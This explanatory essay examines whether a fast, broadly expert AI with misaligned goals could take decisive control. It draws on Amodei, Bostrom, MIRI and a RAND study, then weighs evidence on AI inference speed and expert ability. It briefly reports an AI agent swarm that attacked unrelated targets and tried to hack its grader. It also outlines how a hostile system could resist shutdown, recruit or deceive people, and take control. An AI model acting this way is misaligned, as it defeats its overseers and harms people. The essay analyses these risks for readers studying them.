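# Would a fast, broadly expert AI with misaligned goals be a decisive threat?

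## What is the claim, and what would "decisive" mean?

The "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is a thought experiment about how much power an advanced AI system could have. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, coined the phrase in 2024. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) asks the reader to imagine that some 50 million people appear somewhere in the world in about 2027, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist, and faster than everyone else. He expects that a major state's national security adviser ought to report the country as "the single most serious national security threat" in a century, and perhaps in all of history. If the country chose to, it would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world", by military means or through influence. Amodei also thinks that humanity's odds are good if it acts decisively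 and carefully.

The geniuses stand for copies of an AI model. Amodei's "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, can do whatever a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing staff, and works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate existing robots and laboratory equipment. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though Amodei notes that the response time of the physical world, or of the software the model works with, may limit this. His figures are not quite consistent. In the thought experiment, AI systems operate "hundreds of times faster than humans", but the country takes only ten cognitive actions for each one of ours. A tenfold advantage fits a decade of thinking into a year and a hundredfold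 advantage fits in a century, so it matters a good deal which figure is closer to the measured speed of AI systems.

Amodei's adviser has several worries, including that terrorists or a dictator could use the country for their own ends, that even a peaceful country could cause an economic shock, and that the country itself could be hostile. Only the last is at issue here. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that such a system was likely if existing trends held for another year or two. What it could do once built doesn't depend on whether he is right about that.

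### Faster, more numerous or better

Superintelligence means a system that far exceeds people in nearly all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave this debate much of its vocabulary, divided it into three forms, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of his chapter, sets out:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. The outside world would seem very slow to it.
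- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. According to EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, the whole has to outstrip any current cognitive system by a wide margin, across many very general domains.
- A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

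Each form suits different work. A collective, for instance, does well on tasks that can be split into parts and badly on others. Bostrom thought any of the three forms could eventually build the others, so all three could reach the same results in the long run.

Amodei's country is fast and numerous. It is less clear how far it is also better in Bostrom's third sense, but the argument doesn't need it to be. A system with the knowledge of a good expert in most fields, running at high speed in many copies, is enough to raise the question. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), places a system of merely expert ability between human-level AI and superintelligence. To count as superintelligence in the report, a system would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology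 of 2010, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

A decade of work by tens of thousands of experts amounts to several hundred thousand years of thinking. The country of geniuses, with fifty million minds running at ten times human speed, would do 500 million years of thinking in a year, so it would match the experts' total in less than a day. Matching their results would probably take much longer, because some problems can't be divided among many workers and many need experiments that take a fixed amount of time. Thinking time is therefore a poor measure of what such a system could achieve, although it is the easiest one to calculate.

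### Misaligned goals and the pursuit of power

An AI system has misaligned goals if it pursues something that conflicts with what its makers, or people in general, want. This need not involve malice, or even an interest in people. *The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on AI risk for two decades, uses the example of a system whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. If someone switches the system off or gives it a different goal, the ball stays where it is, so preventing either serves the system's goal. Money, computers and influence would help the system deal with later obstacles. People could create such obstacles, for instance by building a second AI system with other aims. The same reasoning applies if the goal is to prove theorems or maximise a company's profits, which is why an agent with almost any long-term goal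 might seek power.

Amodei considers this a vague argument about incentives that people mistake for a proof. He points out that the models companies actually train inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations from their training text, and do not seem to pursue one coherent goal by whatever means work best. He still expects that some of their strange behaviour could be persistent and destructive. A model might conclude that it is playing a video game that it wins by defeating all other players. The two accounts differ on how likely trouble is, but much less on what a hostile system would need to succeed, because it would face obstacles such as armies and power cuts whether it was confused or calculating.

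### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" in asking whether a single AI project might come to dictate the future. Katja Grace's summary of his chapter, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), gives his definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". Being the strongest actor in the world is not enough, because the holder must be able to prevail against all the others together. The level required also depends on what those others have. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have sufficed to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not suffice today. By the same reasoning, an AI system could have a decisive advantage over a world without comparable systems and lose it once its opponents have their own.

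Even in hindsight, it can be hard to tell whether someone had a decisive advantage. In the discussion under Grace's summary, one reader gave the American atomic monopoly of 1945 as an example, arguing that the United States could have bombed Soviet cities, built more bombs and then dominated the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it.

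The definition also assumes a single agent. Grace points out that the copies of an AI program could together be worth more than the rest of humanity's efforts and still give nobody a decisive advantage, because different owners would be using them for different purposes. This is what usually happens with new technologies. Comparing fifty million copies to a country makes sense only if the copies act together. Bostrom thought that duplication might make this easier, since copies of one system could share the same goals.

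Researchers disagree about how large the lead would have to be. Bostrom observed that leading technology projects have typically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next, and argued that if progress accelerates sharply, a short lead could become a very large gap in capability. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a guest contribution to Grace's summary, countered that technologies normally spread, and that a small group with a better method still falls behind a much larger world unless the method is overwhelmingly better. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he called conceivable but unlikely. One reader objected that a project need not outproduce the world if it can defeat the world's armies or steal what it needs. Christiano answered that this requires being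 better at theft than everyone else, and that a rich firm is more likely to have its assets seized than to start seizing other people's. He accepted that a very fast jump in capability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised the world. The disagreement is therefore largely about how abrupt the change would be and who would anticipate it.

### Three outcomes

Discussions of AI risk often conflate several outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that when AI researchers give their probability of "doom", some mean human extinction and others include wider disasters. Policy documents tend to use the term "loss of control". The International AI Safety Report, quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), defines this as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

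Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, found no agreed definition of loss of control and proposed grading events by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) restates their grades as deviation, which is low on both scales; bounded loss of control, which is severe but can be ended; and strict loss of control, which is severe and permanent. These grades omit a change that hurts few people at first but that nobody can reverse. Stix and colleagues also leave human disempowerment out of their scope, and their example of the strict grade is extinction. This is a problem when judging whether a threat is decisive, because a successful takeover might leave people alive but no longer in charge. It is better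 to distinguish three outcomes.

**Serious but recoverable harm** requires the least of an AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The incident did minimal economic damage. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm with similar misalignment and greater ability could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a disaster, but governments, armies and engineers could still respond. Such an attacker only has to find something easier to damage than to defend. As Amodei remarks of human attackers, actors with little power can do this, whereas seizing power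 means overcoming everyone else.

The word "decisive" properly applies to **permanent loss of human control**. The system has to keep defeating or preventing every attempt to shut it down, but nobody has to die. People could keep running the power stations and chip factories, whether for pay, under threat or without knowing whom they work for, so the system would not need robots to replace them at first. *Signals in the Noise* describes the work of researchers who argue that the same outcome could come gradually, with people losing their influence over society as AI systems take over their roles, without any coordinated bid for power. A gradual loss would involve no contest, and so no decisive advantage in Bostrom's sense.

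**Extinction** would require further physical capabilities. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, examined with two colleagues whether AI could kill everyone, and described the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). Launching all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens might come close to killing everyone, but something would still have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. An AI system might also manufacture a few hundred megatons of greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, but it would have to evade international monitoring. Vermeer concluded that the system would need four things: the objective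 of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to recruit human help and hide its actions, and the ability to keep running without people. The last requirement most clearly separates extinction from takeover, because a system that killed its maintenance workers too early would soon stop working.

MIRI would dispute the first of the four. It argues that extinction can be a side effect, because a system that multiplies its machinery fast enough could make the Earth uninhabitable with waste heat, whatever its goal. This argument doesn't require the system to aim at killing people, but it assumes far more industrial capacity than a takeover requires.

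### The argument

The argument has four premises and concludes that a single AI system, or a set of copies acting as one, would be a decisive threat if its goals were misaligned.

1. The system is much faster than people.
2. It is expert across most fields.
3. It can turn these advantages into power, despite the limits that experiments, construction and other physical processes set.
4. Nobody stops it in time.

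If all four premises hold, the system could take permanent control. Speed and expertise are properties of the system, and researchers can test AI models for both. Whether they lead to power also depends on the outside world, including how long a factory takes to build and whether greater intelligence wins conflicts. The words "in time" link the fourth premise to the third, because governments, companies and other AI systems may notice the system while it waits months for equipment. The premises don't have to hold in an extreme form. Some writers think that human-level ability would be enough, given enough copies.

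The argument is conditional on misalignment. Someone can accept all four premises and still expect no takeover because they expect AI systems to have acceptable goals. Amodei comes fairly close to this position. He thinks his "country of geniuses" would have a good chance of conquering the world if it tried, but he denies that one can conclude from first principles that misalignment is inevitable, or even probable. It is equally consistent to think that a system could be thoroughly hostile but too weak to matter.

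MIRI makes a much stronger claim: misaligned goals are very likely, and human extinction is the default result of building superintelligence. It puts the probability of extinction above 90 percent without an aggressive policy response. The system it describes surpasses people "in all capacities, including economic, scientific, and military ones". MIRI asks the reader to picture, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times normal speed, adding two hundred years of scientific progress every week. It compares a conflict with such a system to a 21st-century army fighting an 11th-century one. MIRI concedes that technology would not advance ten thousand times faster, because tests take time, but it expects a fast thinker to need far fewer tests.

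The difference in speed is considerable. At Amodei's 10 to 100 times human speed, two hundred years of thinking take between two and twenty years, which is long enough for elections, wars and rival AI projects. The difference in definition matters more. A system defined as surpassing humanity in military capacity is able to win a conflict by definition, so the open question is whether anyone will build it. If a system is defined only as fast and expert, the third and fourth premises need separate evidence.

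## How much faster than people can an AI system think?

### Neurons and transistors

The highest estimates of an AI system's speed come from comparing nerve cells with electronics. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints a passage from Bostrom's book in which he makes this comparison. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, while processors can communicate at the speed of light, some 2.5 million times faster. Because neurons are so slow, the brain has to do many things at once. Bostrom calculated that whatever it does in under a second can't involve much more than a hundred steps in sequence, and perhaps only a few dozen. Computers don't have this limit, so he expected digital minds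 to do much better at tasks that require many steps in sequence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI went further in a 2008 chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which considered a mind running a million times faster than a human one. Such a mind would do about 19,000 years of thinking in a week. He and his colleague Nate Soares have since used a smaller number. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they allow a thousand sequential transistor operations for every neuron spike. Transistors switch billions of times a second and the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times, so the machine would still be 10,000 times faster. They offer this number as an illustration of what physics permits, not as a forecast. It leaves out the processing that determines whether a neuron fires, though they would be surprised if that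 took well over a thousand sequential steps.

These ratios compare the speeds of components, and they depend heavily on which speeds are used. AI Impacts estimates that the average neuron fires 0.1 to 2 times a second. Using this average instead of the peak rate would raise the ratio of computer speed to brain speed to at least a billion, without changing how quickly either solves a problem.

### From clock speed to thinking speed

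A chip's clock ticks about once a nanosecond, but a language model can take millions of ticks to produce one token. The forum post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* lists the delays on the A100, an Nvidia AI chip. Fetching a number from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and fetching it from the next nearest takes 200 or more. A matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a neural network, takes at least 4.5 microseconds, and one large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A typical language model might do 200 of these larger multiplications in sequence to produce one token, which takes 20 milliseconds, or 50 tokens a second.

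An engineer who works on AI chips replied that this reflects how companies choose to build hardware. A designer could give every connection in the network its own multiplying circuit, as the brain in effect does, and run a model the size of GPT-3.5 one or two million times faster than a brain. The engineer estimated that this would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100, the A100's successor. The original poster objected that a much larger machine of this kind would be more than a kilometre across, so the speed of light would limit it to about 300,000 cycles a second. The engineer answered that separate chips could pass results along like an assembly line, and that nobody builds such a machine because companies earn far more from the same silicon by serving many users slowly.

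The brain looks quite fast when measured by total operations. The post puts its capacity at around 10^15 operations a second, about the same as an H100, but the brain uses 20 watts of power and the H100 uses 700. A language model of the time needed between 10^11 and 10^12 operations per token, so a computer with the brain's capacity could in principle have produced 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. However, Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, notes that to match a brain, a computer would also have to meet other constraints, including on memory. Memory is the main constraint for language models.

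### One token at a time

A language model writes tokens one at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For each token, the chip must read from memory the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training. This usually takes longer than the arithmetic. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore gives a simple upper limit on speed, which is the rate at which the chip can read memory divided by the size of the weights.

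If a model reads 100 gigabytes of weights per token and the chip's memory delivers 8 terabytes a second, each token takes at least 12.5 milliseconds. The model therefore cannot exceed 80 tokens a second, however fast the chip calculates. By the same calculation, a phone whose memory delivers 77 gigabytes a second can run a model with 8 billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, at about 19 tokens a second. Current phones achieve speeds in this range.

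The obvious remedy is to split the weights among several chips that read at the same time. With 64 chips, the limit in the example rises to 5,120 tokens a second. But a neural network consists of layers, and within each layer the chips must combine their partial results several times before any of them can go on. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula that includes this delay:

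*time per token = 2 × L × r × h × (√N − 1) + M / (N × B)*

Here *L* is the number of layers, *r* the number of exchanges per layer, *h* the time a signal takes from one chip to the next, *N* the number of chips, *M* the size of the weights and *B* the memory speed of one chip. Erdil uses four exchanges per layer and one microsecond per hop. If the example model has 80 layers, 64 chips take 0.2 milliseconds to read the weights and about 4.5 milliseconds to communicate, which cuts the speed from 5,120 tokens a second to about 210. The model runs fastest on 12 chips, at about 380 tokens a second, and each additional chip slows it down. The formula overstates the delay in large groups, since engineers can connect the chips in more efficient patterns, but the best number of chips is still finite even for an owner who doesn't care about cost.

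In Erdil's fuller model, the maximum speed of several well-known language models on H100 chips ranges from 106 to 215 tokens a second. These figures already include a common shortcut, speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass. Newer chips have raised the maximum only modestly. For a model with 70 billion weights and no speculative decoding, Erdil calculates a maximum of 105 tokens a second on Nvidia's V100, 132 on the A100 and 152 on the H100, a gain of 45 percent over two generations. *LIMINAL* (2025), another analysis of these limits, also treats the delay from synchronising chips as an unavoidable limit, alongside memory speed and computing capacity.

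Some companies avoid slow memory reads by keeping the model's weights in memory on the processor itself. This memory is much faster, but each chip has very little of it, so a large model needs a great many chips.

### Why providers don't sell the maximum speed

Once a chip has read the weights, it can use them for many users' requests in little extra time. In an example from *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026), a small model with 7 billion weights running on an A100 can generate about 145 tokens a second for a single conversation, while the chip's arithmetic units could handle roughly 10,000. Serving one customer at a time would leave most of the hardware idle, so providers process requests in batches. Larger batches make each token cheaper but eventually slow down responses for everyone.

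For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, Erdil finds that 48 chips could serve one request at 122 tokens a second. It makes more commercial sense to use 8 chips to serve 58 requests at once, which gives each user 61 tokens a second at $1.31 per million tokens. At Erdil's rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the faster arrangement would cost about $220 per million tokens if it served only one user. Serving a modest batch of requests together would lower that cost considerably with little loss of speed. An AI system that controlled its own hardware could therefore run faster than the versions on sale, but on the same chips the gain would be closer to twofold than a hundredfold.

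### Measured speeds in late 2026

Speeds on the market roughly match this arithmetic. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the testing company Artificial Analysis lists 45 to 49 tokens a second for the model OpenAI released in September 2026, down from 54 in an earlier measurement. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Claude Opus 5 that runs at about 2.5 times the standard speed, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed*, from the same publisher, describes a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion weights that gains speed by using only 49 billion of them for each token. The highest figure is 1,000 tokens a second, which the blogger jezzarax lists in *Quick LLM API pricing comparison* for a small open model on specialised chips from the company Groq.

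A person who speaks 150 words a minute produces about three tokens a second, which gives the following multiples.

| System | Tokens per second | Multiple of human speech | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 45–54 | 15–18 | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53 | 18 | *Claude Debuts Another Opus* |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69 | 23 | Artificial Analysis |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78 | 26 | *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* |
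| Claude Opus 5, fast mode | about 130 | about 45 | *Claude Debuts Another Opus* |
| GPT-OSS 20B on Groq chips | 1,000 | about 330 | jezzarax |

The fastest AI models are not the most capable. Celeris-1 and Mercury 2.5 are the fastest on Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, but neither is among its leaders in intelligence. A smaller network has fewer weights to read from memory and fewer layers to compute, so a developer can nearly always make a model faster by accepting worse answers.

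Models read much faster than they write. Someone who reads 240 words a minute takes in about five tokens a second, and the large models write about ten times faster than that. They can read faster still, because the whole text already exists and the chip can process its parts at the same time. Genewein and colleagues note that current models can take in several books in seconds. A person needs about seven hours to read a book of 100,000 words, so models already read roughly ten thousand times faster than people.

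### Why tokens are a poor measure of thought

People do much of their thinking without words, and a model may write thousands of tokens on a problem that an expert solves at a glance. GPT-6 Astra has five effort settings, which determine how much it reasons before it answers. It generates tokens at almost the same speed on all of them, but Artificial Analysis found that the time per task rose from 3.1 minutes on the lowest setting to 19.2 on the highest, while the score on its index of nine tests rose from 43 to 57. The middle setting achieved most of that gain, scoring 55 at 8 minutes per task.

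Estimates of the speed difference depend on what is measured. A model that does 200 matrix multiplications in sequence per token and produces 50 tokens a second performs 10,000 sequential steps a second, while Bostrom puts the brain's limit at about a hundred. The model would be a hundred times faster if one multiplication did as much as one step in the brain, but nobody knows whether it does. For multiplying large numbers, the ratio is ten billion or more, according to the discussion under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. A better test is how long an AI system takes to finish a piece of work that a person would also consider finished.

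### Time to finish a task

Task times vary much more than token speeds. On the nine tests, GPT-6 Luna takes 0.6 minutes per task at its lowest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading Chinese model, takes 37 minutes, according to the latest version of the company's *LLM Leaderboard*. Artificial Analysis calculates these times by dividing the number of tokens by the token speed, so they don't include time spent waiting for a program to run or a web page to load.

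AI systems work more slowly when they operate an ordinary computer screen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives results for OSWorld 2.0, a test in which a model operates a computer. In simulations of the delays, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and succeeded on 72.6 percent of tasks, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took 75 minutes and succeeded on 65.7 percent. Task times can evidently fall by almost half between models without a comparable increase in token speed.

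Failed attempts add to the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a measure that divides the cost of one attempt by the chance that it succeeds. Dividing Astra's 40 minutes per attempt in the same way gives about 55 minutes per success. This calculation assumes that the system can tell when it has succeeded and that failures are random, since retrying doesn't help with a task the system always fails.

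Human review can remove most of the remaining speed advantage. The same METR note mentions GDPval, a test based on professional work, for which researchers combined the model's working time with the time experts spend checking the result and redoing it when it isn't good enough. In a made-up example, an expert takes eight hours to write a report and a model takes five minutes. A reviewer then spends an hour on the model's report, and half the time the expert has to start again. The model writes 96 times faster, but a finished report takes about five hours on average, which is only 1.6 times faster than the expert working alone. Even if the reviewer accepted every report, the gain would be about sevenfold.

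An AI system working against people would not wait for their approval, so speed ratios that include time for human review understate how fast it could act. It would still have to find its own mistakes, and checking its work at machine speed would help where a computer can verify the answer, as with code or a proof, but much less where the only test is how a person reacts.

Some large projects suggest larger speedups. Genewein and colleagues cite a project in which AI agents translated Bun, a 500,000-line program, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. A programmer who translated 500 lines every working day would need about four years, roughly a hundred times as long. This compares one person with however many agents worked at once, so it doesn't measure the speed of a single agent. Translation is also a favourable case, since the old program defines what the new one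 should do.

The speed multiple also applies only to tasks that the system can finish. In July 2026, METR described a "tortoise-hare" pattern on most tasks, in which agents do better than people on small budgets of money or time but then level off, and people overtake them on larger budgets. METR adds that this could change. Until it does, a system may do an afternoon's work fifty times faster than an expert but never finish a project that would take the expert a year.

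### What long tasks cost

Speed is also less useful if money limits how much the system can run. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asked what AI agents cost per hour of human work. He used METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model succeeds at half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. Ord divided the model's cost for a task of that length by the hours people need for it. If a model costs $26 to run on a task that takes people two hours, it costs $13 an hour, even if it finishes in ten minutes.

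Human software engineers cost $120 an hour. At the task lengths where each was cheapest, the AI models cost between $0.40 an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, and $40, for OpenAI's o3. They cost much more on tasks near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, while o3 reached $350 an hour on 1.5-hour tasks, half of which it failed. Models with longer time horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that practical use will fall further behind the headline results. He had only a few models to compare, and suspected that the prices for OpenAI's models were several times too high.

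Genewein and colleagues stress falling costs instead. They estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, and cite studies in which the price of reaching a given test score fell by five to thirteen times. At a fourfold fall, o3's $350 would drop below $90 within a year, less than the cost of the human engineer. The two findings are compatible because Ord tracks the best performance available at each moment, while Genewein and colleagues track a fixed level of performance. A new ability tends to be expensive when it first appears and cheap a year or two later. A hostile system's most difficult thinking would therefore use the most computing power when the system was newest and had the fewest rivals.

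### Ten, a hundred or ten thousand times

Good evidence supports a tenfold speed advantage over people. The large models of late 2026 write 15 to 25 times faster than people speak, and their advantage may be considerably larger on tasks they can complete with little checking or retrying.

A hundred times the speed of human speech is 300 tokens a second. Small models on specialised chips exceed this, but that rate is more than twice the speed of Claude Opus 5 in fast mode and above every maximum that Erdil calculated for large models on H100s. Newer hardware could plausibly close the gap, especially for an owner willing to pay for speed. The upper end of Amodei's range of 10 to 100 times human speed is therefore a reasonable extrapolation, and AI systems already reach it in some kinds of work.

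Ten thousand times the speed of human speech would be 30,000 tokens a second, or one every 33 microseconds. Erdil puts the fixed delay of a single exchange between H100 chips at 6.8 microseconds. The example model needs 320 exchanges per token, which limits it to about 460 tokens a second even if reading and arithmetic took no time. A system could get around this limit with hardware of the kind the chip engineer described, or by reaching its conclusions in far fewer steps, and both are physically possible. But outside reading, calculation and similar work, the case for a ten-thousandfold speedup still rests on the speed of transistors, and no measured system comes near it.

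## How much expert knowledge do AI systems have, and what does breadth add?

### Mathematics and computer science

In 2026, AI systems solved several mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, which bears on how regularly prime numbers occur. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November that he and the company's model, Claude, had found a proof. Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. The next day, independent mathematicians reported that several proof-checking programs had accepted the proof.

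Few people expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and forecasters with strong records had put the chance that anyone would solve one of the unsolved problems by the end of the year at 10 percent. In August, three months before the full proof, a research version of Claude tried to prove the hypothesis and failed. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), it did raise the proven minimum share of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6 percent to 67.2 percent.

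In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old guess by Paul Erdős about points in the plane. In September, another settled the Navier–Stokes problem, also on the Millennium list, by showing that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down. OpenAI released 706 results at once in October. Genewein and colleagues also list candidate refutations by both companies of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind much of theoretical computer science. The hypothesis holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, grows exponentially with the size of the problem. In *The Exponential Time Refutation*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) reports that OpenAI's refutation came with a computer-checked Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

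The AI's share of the credit varies. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. People may also have been close to a proof without AI, since mathematicians are still checking a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote unaided. By contrast, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) note in *TheoPhysEval* that some people who prompted AI agents to solve open problems had no formal mathematical expertise.

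### Physics and biology

Chandra and colleagues also ran an unusually broad test of expertise. Specialists contributed 50 unpublished problems from eleven areas of theoretical physics, from fluid flow to cosmology, each with a final answer that was easy to check and hard to guess. A world expert in the relevant speciality could typically solve one in about a day or less, while an expert in a neighbouring speciality would need much longer. Five AI agents then worked on the problems without human hints, though they could search the web and write programs.

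GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 answers right, at an average of under $3 per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46, Gemini 3.8 Flash 34, and the better of two open-weight models 27. Each agent attempted the set only once, so small differences in score may be due to chance. The graders at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but the experts then rechecked their own solutions and found the errors there.

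Chandra and colleagues describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, which extends an existing result by known methods. Contributors often took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed some of its parameters, as a supervisor might for a new graduate student. The results are more remarkable for their breadth than their depth. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the set. Even without web access, Astra and Opus each solved 46 problems, which suggests that they had memorised much of the research literature.

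Biology is a different kind of test because a computer can't check the answer. OpenAI (2026), in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, described how its general-purpose models designed new proteins to attach to chosen targets, with specialised models helping to supply sequences and select candidates. OpenAI said 11 percent of the designs attached to their targets in the laboratory (UA.News, 2026, *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*). That rate is useful when a laboratory can test many designs, though it would be poor for mathematical proofs. If each design had an independent 11 percent chance, a batch of 40 would contain at least one success 99 percent of the time. In practice, the odds would be worse for harder targets.

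### What AI systems still do badly

Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation with a definite answer comes late in research, after someone has chosen a worthwhile question and turned it into something that can be calculated. If the problem proves too hard, a good physicist finds an easier one that is just as interesting. In the team's experience, current agents aren't good at changing direction in this way, and when asked for new problems, they dwell on details that people find uninteresting. The team couldn't quantify this and accepts that other researchers may have had different experiences.

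Stricter grading also exposes weaknesses. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked five models to derive published results in theoretical physics, and then to work out what would follow under different theoretical conditions. The models solved 49 to 68 percent of the first kind of problem and, without reference materials, 19 to 74 percent of the second. With tools, four of the models completed more problems but still made conceptual errors and left out parts of the argument. Chandra and colleagues graded only final answers, so their test would have missed some of these faults.

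AI systems are also weak at learning on the job. Someone who spends six months in a laboratory gets to know its equipment, its staff and its usual mistakes. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so it retains only what it has saved in notes or what fits in its context window, the limited amount of text it can consider at once. Genewein and colleagues list learning beyond the context window as a large open problem, although many researchers are working on it. This may partly explain why METR found that people overtake AI agents when both have large budgets of time or money.

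Physical skill is even harder to learn from text. Much of what a good technician knows is tacit knowledge that nobody has written down, and this matters a great deal in places such as chip factories. A model can specify a protein, but a person or a suitable machine has to make it.

Williams raises the possibility that a model could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still struggle to plan a wedding, because its ability might not extend far beyond abstract fields. Taking control of a country would in some ways be more like planning a wedding, since it is a long project that depends on other people, and no program can check whether a plan is correct. Strong results in mathematics are therefore only indirect evidence that an AI system could take control of a country.

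### The burden of knowledge

A system with expert knowledge of every field might achieve more than a group of people who know one field each. The economist Benjamin Jones gave a reason in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). As science advances, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new. People can respond by studying longer or specialising more narrowly, and narrow specialists need larger teams to cover the same range of knowledge. Jones found that American inventors had become older at their first invention, more specialised and more likely to work in teams.

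Working in teams only partly makes up for specialists' narrow knowledge, because they have to find each other, learn each other's vocabulary and recognise what they know that might help the others. A physicist may know how to solve a biologist's problem but never hear about it. By contrast, an AI company has to train a model only once, and every copy then starts with the same knowledge of physics and biology.

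Breadth could matter a great deal because fields can be combined in so many ways. If science consisted of 100 fields, there would be 4,950 pairs of fields and 161,700 groups of three. A person who had mastered two fields could explore one pair without help. A hundred specialists, one per field, would need 4,950 separate conversations to explore every pair. A system that knew all 100 fields could look for connections in any combination by itself. Most combinations would yield nothing useful, so it would also need a good way to recognise the promising ones.

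Some of the gain from breadth comes from covering many fields. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, on 67 problems from several areas of mathematics. It improved slightly on the best known result for 23 of them and matched it for 36. Gómez-Serrano noted that an expert in the relevant area might have obtained any one of these results in a few months. One system that does the work of many specialists is valuable, but a gain beyond the sum of their work would have to come from combining fields.

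### Joining separate literatures

The information scientist Don Swanson showed in 1986 that published papers can contain the evidence for a discovery that nobody has made. Some medical papers reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold or stress cuts off the blood supply to the fingers, often had unusually thick blood and sticky platelets. Other papers reported that fish oil made blood thinner and platelets less sticky. The two groups of researchers didn't cite each other. Swanson combined their findings and proposed fish oil as a treatment. In 1989, a small controlled trial found that it helped patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, but not the others.

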